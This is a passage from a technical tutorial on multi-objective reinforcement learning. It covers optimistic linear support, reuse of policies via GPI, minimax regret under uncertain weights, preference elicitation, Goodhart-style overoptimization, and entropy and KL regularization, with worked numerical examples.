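|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | (b,d), worth 10 |
| 1 | – | – | – | (a,c), worth 15 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 12 | 6 | (b,c), worth 7 |
| 1/3 | 6.67 | 7.50 | 0.83 | nothing better |
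| 1/2 | 7.50 | 8.33 | 0.83 | nothing better |

These are the same five weights as in the recursive search for breakpoints, but the upper limits also show when it is safe to stop. At x = 0.4, the limit of 12 is the height of the straight line from 10 to 15. Someone who accepts a loss of 1 could stop after three runs, because both remaining gaps are 0.83.

The last two runs only confirm what the algorithm has already found. We can skip them if the successor features of (b,c) are available for every state and action, because we can then compute the optimality region of (b,c). This region runs from 1/3 to 1/2, so (b,c) is optimal at both corners.

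The upper limit is often far too high early on. At x = 0.4 it allows for a gain of 6, but the real gain is 1. This can lead the algorithm to visit corners in a poor order, but the final result is the same because the algorithm still visits every corner whose gap is too large.

The number of training runs is at most proportional to the number of policies in the convex coverage set plus the number of its corner weights. There are about as many corners as policies with two objectives, but there can be many more corners with three or more, which fits the steep running times that Li and colleagues measured for this algorithm. The coverage set also grows with the number of reward features, often exponentially. With more than a few objectives, a user will usually have to stop early and accept the remaining gaps.

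### Guarantees for libraries combined with GPI

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) combined this algorithm with successor features in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, and called the result SFOLS. SFOLS chooses training weights in the same way but stores successor features for every state and action, so the agent can use GPI at new weights instead of following one stored policy.

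They proved a guarantee for libraries that are still incomplete. Suppose each stored policy is optimal at its own training weights wᵢ, and the library is an ε-coverage set, so that the set-max policy loses at most ε at any weight. The loss of GPI at any weight is then at most the smaller of

- ε, and
- 2φ_max/(1−γ) times the largest distance from any weight vector to the nearest wᵢ.

The rewards must be linear in the features, the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and the successor features must be exact. The proof combines two earlier results, that GPI does at least as well as the best stored policy and that its loss is limited by the distance to the nearest training weight.

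After the first two runs in the two-state example, set-max's largest loss is 1, at x = 0.4, so the theorem guarantees that GPI loses at most 1. The distance term is 28.3. If ε is the true largest loss of set-max, the distance term can't be smaller than ε, because the same distance bound already applies to the stored policy with the nearest training weight. The distance term helps only when ε isn't known accurately. The theorem therefore shows that GPI is no worse than set-max, but the evidence that it does better comes from examples and experiments. In this example, GPI loses nothing at any x between 0 and 1, even with two policies.

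One experiment used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. After training only three policies, SFOLS could reproduce every policy in the convex coverage set through GPI. In a modified robot-arm task with four targets and neural networks, SFOLS solved the problem after five policies, and the other methods had not matched it after three times as many. Until the fifth policy, GPI did much better than set-max with the same library. The researchers also gave the agents a new random task every 10,000 steps without warning, and SFOLS always did at least as well as the alternatives.

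These results come from small problems with two to four features, but they suggest that someone using GPI can stop training new policies well before the coverage set is complete. The guaranteed performance at that point will be lower than the actual performance.

### Other rules for choosing the next weight

*Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) proposes training next at the weights where the best stored policy has the lowest value, rather than where the gap is largest, and stopping when the lowest value no longer improves. The resulting set is optimal for the worst-case weights but has no guarantee at other weights, as Alegre and colleagues explain in their 2022 paper.

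In the two-state example, this rule happens to find all three policies, but it can miss one if every action also gives a fixed reward of 2 on objective 1. Every policy's value then rises by 20x, so the losses and breakpoints stay the same. Starting from (a,c), the lowest value is 0, at x = 0, and training there finds (b,d), whose value there is 10. The lowest value is still at x = 0, but no policy does better there, so the search stops without finding (b,c), and set-max still loses 1 at x = 0.4. The value at some weights can be low even under an optimal policy, and more training there cannot raise it.

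Alegre and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a four-room environment with three classes of objects. The worst-case rule gave the best library for the first five policies and then stalled, while SFOLS kept improving. The worst-case rule is therefore reasonable for a very small library, or for a user who cares only about the worst case.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, train at the corner weight where the GPI policy most improves on the best stored policy. They start from that stored policy and, after training, discard any policies that are no longer best at any weight. In the two-state example, this improvement is 7 − 6 = 1 at x = 0.4, which equals the gain from training, whereas the optimistic gap is 6. However, the agent has to evaluate the GPI policy at every corner, while the optimistic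 gap needs only a linear program.

This priority is a lower limit on the gain, so it can be small at a corner where training would help a lot. In the task from the previous section with states A, B and C, the two stored policies tie at x = 0.478, each worth 4.69. GPI leaves in state A and earns 5, for a priority of 0.31, but the best plan earns 8.53, so training would gain 3.84. The method still finds this plan because it eventually trains at every corner, but stopping once the priorities became small would miss it. The optimistic gap, 4.69 here, is the right number for deciding when to stop, even if the GPI improvement sets the order of training.

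### Storing fewer policies than the coverage set

A library can be smaller than the coverage set if the agent uses the option keyboard, which applies GPI with different weights in different states. Alegre and colleagues call such a library a behaviour basis, and their 2025 paper gives an algorithm for building one.

In the task with states A, B and C, the coverage set has three policies: one takes g twice, one takes h twice, and one takes g and then h. The option keyboard can produce all three from the first policy alone. It uses weights (1,0) to go on from A and weights (0,1) to take h in B or C.

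The algorithm alternates between training a meta-policy, which chooses the weights for each state, and training ordinary policies. It trains the meta-policy on the corner weights of the policies it can currently produce, then looks for corner weights that the keyboard cannot yet solve and trains an ordinary policy for one of them. It finds these by checking whether a single different action, followed by the meta-policy's usual behaviour, would earn more. If such an action still exists once the meta-policy has finished training, no choice of weights can make the keyboard take it, so the library needs another policy. An unfinished meta-policy can also fail this test because it has not yet learned to use the existing policies. In that case, training it further leaves no better action, even without adding a policy to the library.

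In experiments on a mining-cart task and a driving task, each with three features, the method did better than SFOLS with the same number of stored policies. In the mining task, it was close to optimal with two or three policies. In a robot task with two to eight target locations, its lead over SFOLS grew with the number of targets. The comparison did not favour the new method, because both methods had the same number of interactions per stored policy and the new one had to use half of them for the meta-policy. With more targets, picking training weights at random also became more competitive, so careful selection seems to matter less when the keyboard can already express many behaviours.

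A smaller basis means fewer ordinary policies to train and store, but the meta-policy still has to perform well at every weight. A user with only a few objectives may prefer the plain coverage set because each policy in it is easy to inspect.

### When training is only approximately optimal

If each training run returns only a policy within ε of optimal at its own weights, optimistic linear support still produces an ε-coverage set, by a theorem of Roijers that Alegre and colleagues cite in 2022. The errors don't add up over the runs, because when the queue is empty, the library is within ε of optimal at every corner, and the largest loss is at a corner. If the algorithm stops early, with a largest remaining gap of τ, the loss can be as high as τ + ε, because the true optimum at each solved weight may be ε higher than the value used in the upper limit. Errors in the stored successor features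 add to this loss, and GPI can magnify them by a factor of 2/(1−γ).

In practice, nobody knows ε. Suppose the run at x = 0.4 in the two-state example stops too soon and returns (b,d) again, worth 6. The algorithm finds no new value vector, so the queue empties and it reports a complete library of two policies, even though the actual loss at x = 0.4 is 1.

Several checks can reveal such a failure:

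- **Compare every policy at every training weight.** Each policy should be the best in the library at its own weights. If training at x = 0.9 returned (b,c), worth 9.5, and training at x = 0.6 returned (a,c), the comparison would show that (a,c) is worth 13.5 at 0.9. The run at 0.9 therefore fell short by at least 4.
- **Run the GPI policy at the solved weights.** It cannot beat a true optimum. After the failed run at x = 0.4, GPI earns 7 where the library records an optimum of 6.
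- **Test changes of a single action.** If changing one action at the training weights raises the value, the policy is not optimal from every state. In the failed run, taking c instead of d in state 2 would be better.

Nemecek and Parr suggest estimating the errors in stored successor features by running each policy on the task it was trained for. This shows whether the recorded value is correct, but not whether a better policy exists.

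Noise can also keep the search from ending. Suppose two runs return the same policy, (b,c), but estimate its value vector as (10.02, 4.98) and (9.98, 5.01). The algorithm treats these as different policies and creates a false corner at x = 0.43, where their lines cross. Signs of this problem are nearly identical value vectors, corners that crowd together, and new policies whose gains are no larger than the differences between repeated evaluations. The algorithm can prevent it by requiring each new policy to beat the library by more than those differences.

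All these checks can miss an error that the runs share. If no run ever explores part of the environment, the solved values are all too low, and so are the upper limits computed from them. The gaps then shrink to zero even though the loss remains. A more demanding test is to train again at a few corner weights, from a different starting policy and with much more exploration. Any result above the upper limit proves that at least one earlier run did not find an optimal policy.

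## Acting when the weights are estimated

So far, we have treated the new weights as exact. In practice, someone estimates them from prices, a user's answers or a list of rewards, and runs the policy that is optimal for the estimates. The loss from an estimation error depends on both its size and where the breakpoints lie.

### How an error in the weights becomes a loss

An error in the estimated weight causes no loss if no breakpoint lies between the estimate and the true weight. In the two-state example, this happens when x is estimated as 0.55 but is really 0.8. Estimating x as 0.35 when it is really 0.3 causes a loss of 0.5, because the breakpoint at 1/3 lies between them. The estimate selects (b,c), which has value 6.5 at x = 0.3, instead of (b,d), which has value 7.

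With two objectives, the loss is a sum over the breakpoints between the true weight and the estimate. Each breakpoint adds its distance from the true weight times the change in the slope of V* there. In the example, the slope rises by 15 at x = 1/3 (from −10 to 5) and by 10 at x = 1/2 (from 5 to 15). If the true weight is 0.3 and the estimate is 0.6, the loss is 15 × 1/30 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.5.

The loss grows linearly with the distance from the true weight to a breakpoint between it and the estimate. Moving the estimate further past that breakpoint does not change the loss until the estimate reaches the next one. With a true weight of 0.3, estimates of 0.35 and 0.49 both give a loss of 0.5.

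### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose the estimate of x is always 0.1 too high, and the true x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The error causes a loss only if x is less than 0.1 below a breakpoint. Just below 1/3, the loss is 15 times the distance to the breakpoint, so it ranges from 0 to 1.5 and averages 0.75. One-tenth of all weights are in this interval, so it adds 0.075 to the overall average. Just below 1/2, the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, which adds 0.05. The average loss is therefore 0.125, and the largest loss is 1.5.

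An error of e can change the chosen policy only when the true weight is close to a breakpoint. The share of such weights is proportional to e, and so is the average loss among them. The average loss over all weights is therefore proportional to e², here 12.5e². The worst loss does not depend on that share and is proportional to e, here 15e.

| Error in x | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
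| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |

If the error varies independently of x, its mean square replaces e² in the average. If x is estimated by averaging n independent, unbiased measurements, the mean squared error and the average loss fall in proportion to 1/n. The typical error and the loss at an unlucky weight fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

The factor 12.5 is half the total change in the slope of V*, which rises from −10 at x = 0 to 15 at x = 1. The average loss therefore doesn't depend on the number of breakpoints, apart from effects near the two ends, but the worst loss does. If the same total change were spread evenly over a very large number of small breakpoints, the loss from an error of 0.1 would be about 0.125 at every weight, instead of up to 1.5 at some weights.

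The average loss also depends on the true weights being spread out. A user whose weight is always 0.3, with an estimate that is always 0.4, loses 0.5 every time. An owner who serves many different users can reasonably plan for the average, but one who serves a single user near a breakpoint can't. Small gaps between action values at the estimate can be a sign that a breakpoint is near.

### Minimax regret over a set of weights

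Sometimes the owner can say only that the weights lie in some set. Minimax regret then chooses the policy whose largest loss over the set is as small as possible. As in optimistic linear support, a policy's largest loss over a set with flat sides is at one of the corners, so a linear program can find the best policy:

1. List the corners w₁, …, wₙ of the set.
2. Solve the MDP at each corner to get V*(w₁), …, V*(wₙ).
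3. Find visit counts d(s,a) and a number z that satisfy the flow equations and V*(wᵢ) − Σ d(s,a) wᵢ·φ(s,a) ≤ z at every corner, with z as small as possible.
4. In each state, choose action a with probability d(s,a) divided by the total for that state.

In the two-state example, suppose x lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The optimal values at the two ends are 7 and 9.

| Policy | Loss at x = 0.3 | Loss at x = 0.6 | Largest loss |
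|---|---|---|---|
| (b,d) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (b,c) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (a,c) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (a,d) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The best deterministic policy is (b,c), but randomizing improves on it. If the policy takes a instead of b in state 1 with probability p, the loss is 0.5 + 2p at x = 0.3 and 1 − p at x = 0.6. Both losses are 0.83 at p = 1/6. The 0.83 is a limit on the expected loss, so a single run can do worse.

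Choosing a policy by the midpoint of the range can risk a larger loss than necessary. If x could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.72, using the midpoint, 0.51, would mean choosing (a,c), which can lose 2.5, while (b,c) can lose at most 2.2.

With many objectives, listing the corners is impractical because a separate range for each of 20 weights gives about a million of them. An alternative is to start with a few weight vectors, solve the linear program, find the weight vector at which the resulting policy loses most, add it to the list and repeat. Finding that vector is the hard part because it requires maximizing a convex function, which can have many local maxima. Sampling weight vectors at random avoids this search but can miss the worst one. If a new sample gives a loss above the reported maximum, the first sample was too small.

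The guarantee also fails if the true weights lie outside the set. At x = 0.8, for example, the randomized policy loses 2.5, three times the guaranteed limit.

### Why not maximize the worst-case value?

A more familiar form of caution is to choose the policy with the highest worst-case value. For x between 0.3 and 0.6, that policy takes b in state 1 and, in state 2, takes d with probability 1/3 and c otherwise. Its value vector is (6⅔, 6⅔), so it earns 6⅔ whatever the weights are. At x = 0.6 it earns 2.33 less than the optimal policy, a loss almost three times the minimax-regret limit. The loss can be this large because the worst case falls at weights where no policy can earn much, and the criterion doesn't count what the user gives up at other weights.

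Xu and Mannor make this criticism in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* and propose a compromise. They maximize λ times the value at the estimated rewards plus (1−λ) times the worst-case value. They use parametric linear programming to find the best policies for every λ from 0 to 1, so the user can see the whole trade-off before choosing.

Suppose the estimate in the two-state example is x = 0.55 and the range is still 0.3 to 0.6. The policy (a,c) is worth 8.25 at the estimate and 4.5 in the worst case, while (b,c) is worth 7.75 and 6.5. Switching from (a,c) to (b,c) loses 0.5 at the estimate and gains 2 in the worst case, which many users would accept. Switching from (b,c) to the most cautious policy loses another 1.08 at the estimate and gains only 0.17 in the worst case.

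Xu and Mannor tried their method on a machine whose running cost rises with age and is uncertain. They drew the costs at random 300 times for each policy. Policies that gave most weight to the estimated costs had the lowest average cost, but did worse under measures that penalize large deviations heavily.

Their model assumes that the rewards in different states can be wrong independently, and can differ between visits to the same state. This is too pessimistic when all the rewards depend on one unknown weight vector. For (b,c), the worst case would combine x = 0.6 in state 1 with x = 0.3 in state 2, for a value of 5, but no single x in the range gives (b,c) a value below 6.5.

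### Choosing questions by their effect on the loss

When a user is available, asking them questions can shrink the set of possible weights. If the user compares two outcomes with value vectors ψ and ψ′, the answer gives the sign of w·(ψ − ψ′), which rules out the weights on one side of a plane.

When the weight x is between 0.3 and 0.6, asking the user to compare (10,5) with (15,0) shows whether x is above or below 1/2, and comparing (10,5) with (0,10) shows whether it is above or below 1/3. After these two answers, the owner knows the optimal policy and the loss is zero, although x may still lie anywhere in a range 0.17 wide. An owner who instead halves the range of x twice may end up with 0.45 to 0.525. This range is less than half as wide, but it contains the breakpoint at 1/2, so the best deterministic policy can still lose 0.25.

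Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied this idea to MDPs with partly specified rewards. They compute a minimax-regret policy, then ask the user whether a particular reward is above a given bound, choosing questions that should reduce the regret. In their experiments, this gave near-optimal policies while many rewards were still known only imprecisely.

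*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) compares questions that reduce regret with questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights. Simulated users chose between two paths for a robot. The regret method finds the best path for each of two candidate weight vectors and adds the two losses from swapping the paths. It multiplies this sum by the current probabilities of both weight vectors and presents the user with the pair of paths that has the highest result. The sum of the two losses resembles the right-hand side of the central inequality for reused policies, though Wilde and colleagues measure each loss relative to the optimum. The uncertainty method presents the pair of paths whose comparison would be most informative about the weights, as measured by entropy.

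They ran ten questions per user, 200 times for each task:

- In a driving task with four features, the two methods found equally good paths, although the entropy method's weights were closer to the truth.
- In a harder version with more features, the entropy method made little progress after six questions. With the regret method, the mean and median error were close to zero after eight.
- In a navigation task with 19 features, the regret method had found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. After eight, the entropy method still had a mean error of about 15% of the optimal cost. Both methods' weight estimates were equally poor.

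The regret method's questions were also easier to answer. In the first driving task, the simulated users gave the answer that matched their true weights 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the entropy method. The regret method asks about paths that differ a lot in value, and the simulated users were designed to make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people make mistakes in the same way.

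A wrong answer is more dangerous if the method treats every answer as certain, because it may then permanently exclude the true weights. An empty set of remaining weights is a clear sign of this. Wilde and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each answer is correct with probability 0.85, so later answers can outweigh a mistake.

### Learning the weights themselves

Questions chosen to reduce regret are useful for the policies available now. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue for learning the weights themselves, because a regret bound for one set of feasible outcomes does not generally hold for another. In organ allocation, the set of feasible outcomes changes with donor supply, the patients and medical practice.

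In the two-state example, (b,c) is certain to be optimal once we know that x lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If action a then improves to give (1.5, 0) instead of (1, 0), the breakpoint in state 1 moves from 1/2 to 0.4, and (b,c) loses 1.25 at x = 0.5. The answers to the earlier questions don't show whether x is above or below 0.4. An estimate of x accurate to within 0.01 would still be useful, because it limits the loss for any set of policies.

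The two aims coincide if the set of outcomes is rich enough. Zilberstein and colleagues consider all non-negative outcome vectors of length 1. For any weight vector u of length 1, the best outcome is u itself, and the loss from using an estimate û is exactly ½‖û − u‖². A small loss over this set therefore requires accurate weights. The loss is quadratic even in the worst case because the set has a curved boundary without corners, so the best outcome changes gradually with the weights.

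Their method has two phases. In the first, it keeps track of all weights consistent with the answers so far and asks the user to compare two outcomes that would tie under the weights at the centre of this set, so that either answer rules out a substantial part of it. In the second, it asks the user to rank a random sample from a large list of candidate outcomes and removes every candidate that the ranking shows to be inferior. The first phase works well in practice, but only the second has a limit on the number of questions needed, and that limit grows slightly faster than the square of the number of objectives. In simulations with six objectives, the combined method reached a given accuracy with fewer questions than a minimax-regret method adapted to the same goal.

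Zilberstein and colleagues then asked 26 people from academic communities to compare outcomes of the whole US heart-transplant system, such as average life-years gained and survival on the waiting list. Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of their answers to ten further random comparisons, or 91% if predictions also count as correct whenever the two outcomes differ by at most 0.1 in estimated value. Some people gave up early, after about eight questions on average, so 40 questions may be too many for some users. The results exclude those who gave up.

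The researchers averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy on historical data. In simulation, it achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. These figures measure value with the averaged weights, so they don't show whether those weights are right. A simple rule that always chose the patient with the most life-years to gain reached 92%, even though life-years had an average weight of only 0.37. The two policies also differ in how they handle future arrivals, but the small gap suggests that large errors in the weights may reduce value only slightly in this problem.

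The choice between the two kinds of question depends mainly on how long the answers must remain useful. Wilde and colleagues' results support both kinds. In the first driving task, a learned path's error predicted its error in new traffic situations much better than the error in the weights did, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.28. In the navigation task, neither predicted the error for new start and goal positions, because each feature described one area of the map and a route through some areas gives little information about how a user feels about the others. An owner who expects new tasks of this kind should ask about the features that the current task never uses.

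### When the user cannot choose

A user who cares about both speed and safety may answer that neither of two options is better overall. Preference-learning methods usually discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as an informative answer, alongside "first is better", "second is better" and "equal". Their model scores both options on every objective. A clear preference is likely when the total difference in scores is large, and "incomparable" is likely when the differences vary widely between objectives.

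They prove that such answers identify the sum of the objectives but not the separate objectives. With two objectives, the answers don't determine which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, because rotating the scores around the direction in which all objectives are equal preserves both the total and the spread.

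This matters when someone later sets weights on the learned objectives. With two objectives, a weight of x on the learned objectives has the same effect as a weight of 0.5 + c(x − 0.5) on the true ones, where c is the unknown ratio of the learned to the true strength of the conflict. If the labels are swapped, the equivalent weight is 0.5 − c(x − 0.5).

Suppose c = 0.5 in the two-state example. Entering 0.3 then selects the best policy for 0.4, which is (b,c), and loses 0.5. If the labels are also swapped, entering 0.9 selects the best policy for 0.3, which is (b,d), and loses 12.5. Asking the user which objective a clearly lopsided outcome does better on would settle the labels. The unknown c is harder to notice because every policy it leads to looks reasonable. One sign is that policies at the extremes of the weight range still compromise between the objectives.

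Drago and colleagues also prove guarantees for c no larger than 1, a condition the person fitting the model can ensure. The policy that is best for equal weights is always recovered. With two objectives, every policy optimal for some weights on the learned objectives is also optimal for some weights on the true ones. With three, policies for weights far from equal may be only approximately Pareto-efficient. However, some good policies can be impossible to obtain. In the two-state example with c = 0.25, the weights entered can only reproduce true weights from 0.375 to 0.625, so (b,d) never appears.

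These results assume the model fits the user's answers exactly. With a finite set of answers, the fitting procedure can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. The error bound for such a solution has a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

### Weights inferred from a list of rewards

Users sometimes supply rewards for particular states or actions, and a program must find weights that reproduce them, usually by least squares. The bound of Tu and colleagues, described earlier, implies that a poor fit causes no loss if it leaves the behaviour unchanged.

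A good fit can also give the wrong behaviour. Suppose a user of the two-state example supplies rewards of 0.45 for a, 0.55 for b, 0.9 for c and 1 for d. No weights reproduce all four, because b and d have the same features. Least squares gives weights of 0.45 and 0.775, so the fitted reward is 0.9 for c and only 0.775 for d. The resulting policy takes c where the user prefers d, and loses 0.5. Raising the second weight to 0.95 increases the squared error by 60%, but puts c and d in the right order and removes the loss.

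Tu and colleagues make corrections of this kind by adding a term that separates high-reward states from low-reward ones. A chosen threshold divides the two groups, and a penalty keeps the fitted rewards close to the least-squares ones. The penalty helped more when most states had informative rewards, and the separation term helped more when rewards were sparse.

The method improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in one set of simulated control problems and 42 of 45 in another set with simulated humanoids. But with one way of representing states, it lowered the success rate on a maze task from 51.5% to 45.7%. The method assumes that similar rankings of rewards lead to similar behaviour, which Tu and colleagues describe as an observation, not a theorem. Comparing the fitted and supplied rewards for the highest-reward states is a quick check, because least squares tends to fit those states poorly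 when they are rare.

### Preferences that arrive late or keep changing

If the weights are unknown during training, an agent can learn the dynamics first and compute a policy once the weights are given. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, work out how much experience this takes. Their MDP has S states, A actions, d objectives and episodes of H steps. The reward features are known but the transition probabilities are not.

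In their first setting, an adversary chooses new weights before each episode and reveals them to the agent. The regret is the total loss over K episodes, measured against the optimal policy for each episode's weights. If x alternates between 0.2 and 0.9 in the two-state example, even the best fixed policy, (a,c), loses 5 in every other episode, so its regret grows in proportion to K.

Wu and colleagues' agent estimates the transition probabilities from all its past episodes, whatever the weights were at the time. It adds a bonus to the value of each action, which shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action in that state. The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the agent never underestimates the optimal value for any weights. The regret in an episode is then at most the bonuses collected, and these shrink over time. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is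 at most of the order of

√(min(d,S) · H²SAK).

They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode falls as 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Going from two objectives to eight doubles the bound if there are at least eight states. Adding objectives beyond S does not change the bound.

In the second setting, the agent explores without any weights and must then compute a policy within ε of optimal for any weights it is given. A variant of the same algorithm needs at most about min(d,S) · H³SA/ε² episodes. The lower bound for any algorithm has H² in place of H³, so this variant is close to the best possible unless episodes are long.

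These guarantees apply to exact weights and to MDPs small enough to list every state. If the agent receives estimated weights instead, its policy is within ε of optimal for those weights, and the error in the estimate adds a further loss. More exploration reduces ε but not this further loss.

### Goodhart's law and when to stop training

Wrong weights can do more harm the longer training continues. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimize it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023) optimized a proxy reward in MDPs and tracked the true reward. In many environments, the true value first rose and then fell.

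Their geometric explanation uses the polytope of visit counts, but the polytope of value vectors shows the same effect when only the weights are wrong. Suppose that in the two-state example, x is estimated to be 0.6 but is actually 0.45. Training starts from a policy that chooses actions at random and moves its value vector in the direction that raises the estimated value fastest. When the vector reaches the polytope's boundary, it has to turn and follow the edge.

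| Point on the path | Value vector | Value at x = 0.6 (estimate) | Value at x = 0.45 (truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | (7.5, 5) | 6.50 | 6.13 |
| First boundary | (8.57, 5.71) | 7.43 | 7.00 |
| (b,c) | (10, 5) | 8.00 | 7.25 |
| (a,c) | (15, 0) | 9.00 | 6.75 |

The estimated value rises along the whole path, but the true value falls over the last part. At first, the path runs in the direction of the estimated weights, which is close enough to the true direction that both values rise. Each turn takes the path further from the estimated direction, and eventually it can move against the true direction.

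Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the estimated and true weights. If the path makes an angle α with the estimated weights, its angle with the true ones is at most α + θ. The true value is certain to rise while α + θ is below 90°, so training should stop when the sum reaches 90°.

In the example, the weight vectors are 17° apart, and α is 0° on the first stretch, 60° on the second and 79° on the third. With θ = 17°, the rule stops at (b,c), which happens to be optimal, but the result depends heavily on θ. If the owner sets θ to 30° to be safe, training stops at the first boundary and forgoes 0.25. If the owner sets θ to 10°, the rule allows the last stretch and the policy loses 0.5.

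The rule prevents the true value from declining, but the loss can still be large. With θ = 17°, the true x could also be as high as 0.77, where stopping at (b,c) loses about 2.7. A minimax-regret policy for the same range of weights loses at most about 0.42. The stopping rule is therefore more useful when the owner can interrupt a training run but can't solve a linear program over policies. A KL penalty, discussed in the next section, also limits how far training moves a policy from its starting point.

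An owner without a reliable θ can save policies during training and ask the user to compare their outcomes. If the user prefers an earlier policy while the estimated value is still rising, training has gone on too long. In the example, a user with x = 0.45 would choose (10,5) over (15,0), although the estimated value is 8 for (10,5) and 9 for (15,0).

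## Making the policy change smoothly with the weights

Near a breakpoint, a small correction to an estimated weight can replace the whole optimal policy, even though the optimal value barely changes. If users would notice such a change, the system's owner may prefer a policy that changes gradually and earns slightly less reward.

### Rewarding randomness

The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action there, and log|A| if it chooses evenly among |A| actions. Entropy regularization adds τ times the entropy to the reward at every step, where the temperature τ is a positive number. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, give the form of the optimal policy:

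π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a, including all later rewards and entropy bonuses.

In state 1 of the two-state example, the action doesn't affect what follows, so only the immediate rewards x and 1−x matter. With τ = 0.1, the probability of action a rises from 0.27 at x = 0.45 to 0.73 at x = 0.55, whereas without regularization it jumps from 0 to 1.

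We can limit how fast the probabilities change in three steps:

1. Moving the weights from w′ to w changes every reward by at most φ_max‖w − w′‖.
2. The action values then change by at most φ_max‖w − w′‖/(1−γ). This is the same limit as without regularization, because the function τ log Σ exp(Q/τ), which replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation, never changes by more than the largest change in Q.
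3. Suppose the action values in a state change at rates v(a) between −1 and 1. The probabilities change at rates π(a)(v(a) − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the average of v under π. The sum of their absolute values is largest when every v(a) is 1 or −1. If the actions with v(a) = 1 have total probability p, the sum is 4p(1−p)/τ, which is at most 1/τ.

In every state, therefore,

Σ_a |π_w(a|s) − π_w′(a|s)| ≤ φ_max‖w − w′‖/(τ(1−γ)).

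Xu proves this for changes in the reward functions with fixed weights. The proof uses only the change in the total reward, so it also covers changes in the weights.

The bound guarantees continuity but is often too loose to show how much the policy changes. When x changes from 0.45 to 0.55, the bound is 28, although the total absolute difference between two distributions is never more than 2. The actual difference in state 1 is 0.92. Only the change in immediate rewards matters in that state, and using it gives a bound of 0.1/τ = 1.

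### The price of smoothness

The regularized policy maximizes reward plus entropy bonus, so its total is at least V*(w), the reward of the best unregularized policy. Its reward alone therefore falls short of V*(w) by at most its bonus. The bonus is at most τ log|A| per step, so the loss is at most τ log|A|/(1−γ).

| Temperature τ | Probability of a at x = 0.45 | Probability of a at x = 0.55 | Loss at x = 0.45 | Limit on the loss |
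|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 3.47 |

Halving τ halves the limit on the loss but doubles the limit on how fast the policy can change. No temperature makes both small.

Smoothing also gives little protection against outdated weights. The policy (b,c), trained at x = 0.45, loses 0.5 at x = 0.55. The smoothed policy with τ = 0.1 loses 0.46 there, and it loses 0.19 even at its own training weight. Smoothing does make results more predictable, since the total on objective 2 falls from 3.8 to 1.4 between these weights rather than from 5 to 0.

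The temperature τ has to scale with the weights. Doubling every weight leaves an unregularized policy unchanged, but it changes the regularized policy in the same way as halving τ. At x = 0.45, it would lower the probability of a from 0.27 to 0.12. If behaviour changes when someone rescales the weights without changing their ratios, the likely cause is that τ was not rescaled with them.

The policy also depends on how the actions are listed. If a designer lists action a twice under different names, its total probability at x = 1/2 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The designer can avoid this by measuring randomness relative to a reference policy that splits the original probability between the two copies.

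### Language models with a KL penalty

Developers who train language models on rewards usually use such a reference. The policy is the model's probability distribution over responses y to a prompt, and the reference π_ref is the model before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) measures how far a distribution p is from q, and is zero only when they are equal. If r(y) is the vector of scores that several reward models give a response, training maximizes

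J_w(π) = E[w·r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a uniform reference, this is entropy regularization apart from a constant.

The optimal policy is

π_w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β)/Z_w,

where Z_w makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives w·r(y) = β log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z_w. Substituting this into the objective leaves

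J_w(π) = β log Z_w − β KL(π‖π_w).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only for π_w. So π_w is optimal, and using the policy for w′ in its place costs exactly

β KL(π_w′‖π_w).

This formula gives the exact loss from reusing a policy, whereas the bounds in earlier sections were often several times the true loss. In an MDP with entropy regularization, the corresponding loss is τ times the expected discounted sum of these divergences over the states the reused policy visits.

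For small errors, the loss is about Var((w′ − w)·r)/(2β), where the variance is over responses from π_w, so it is quadratic in the error. For errors of any size, the loss is at most D²/(8β), where D is the difference between the largest and smallest values of (w′ − w)·r(y) over all responses y.

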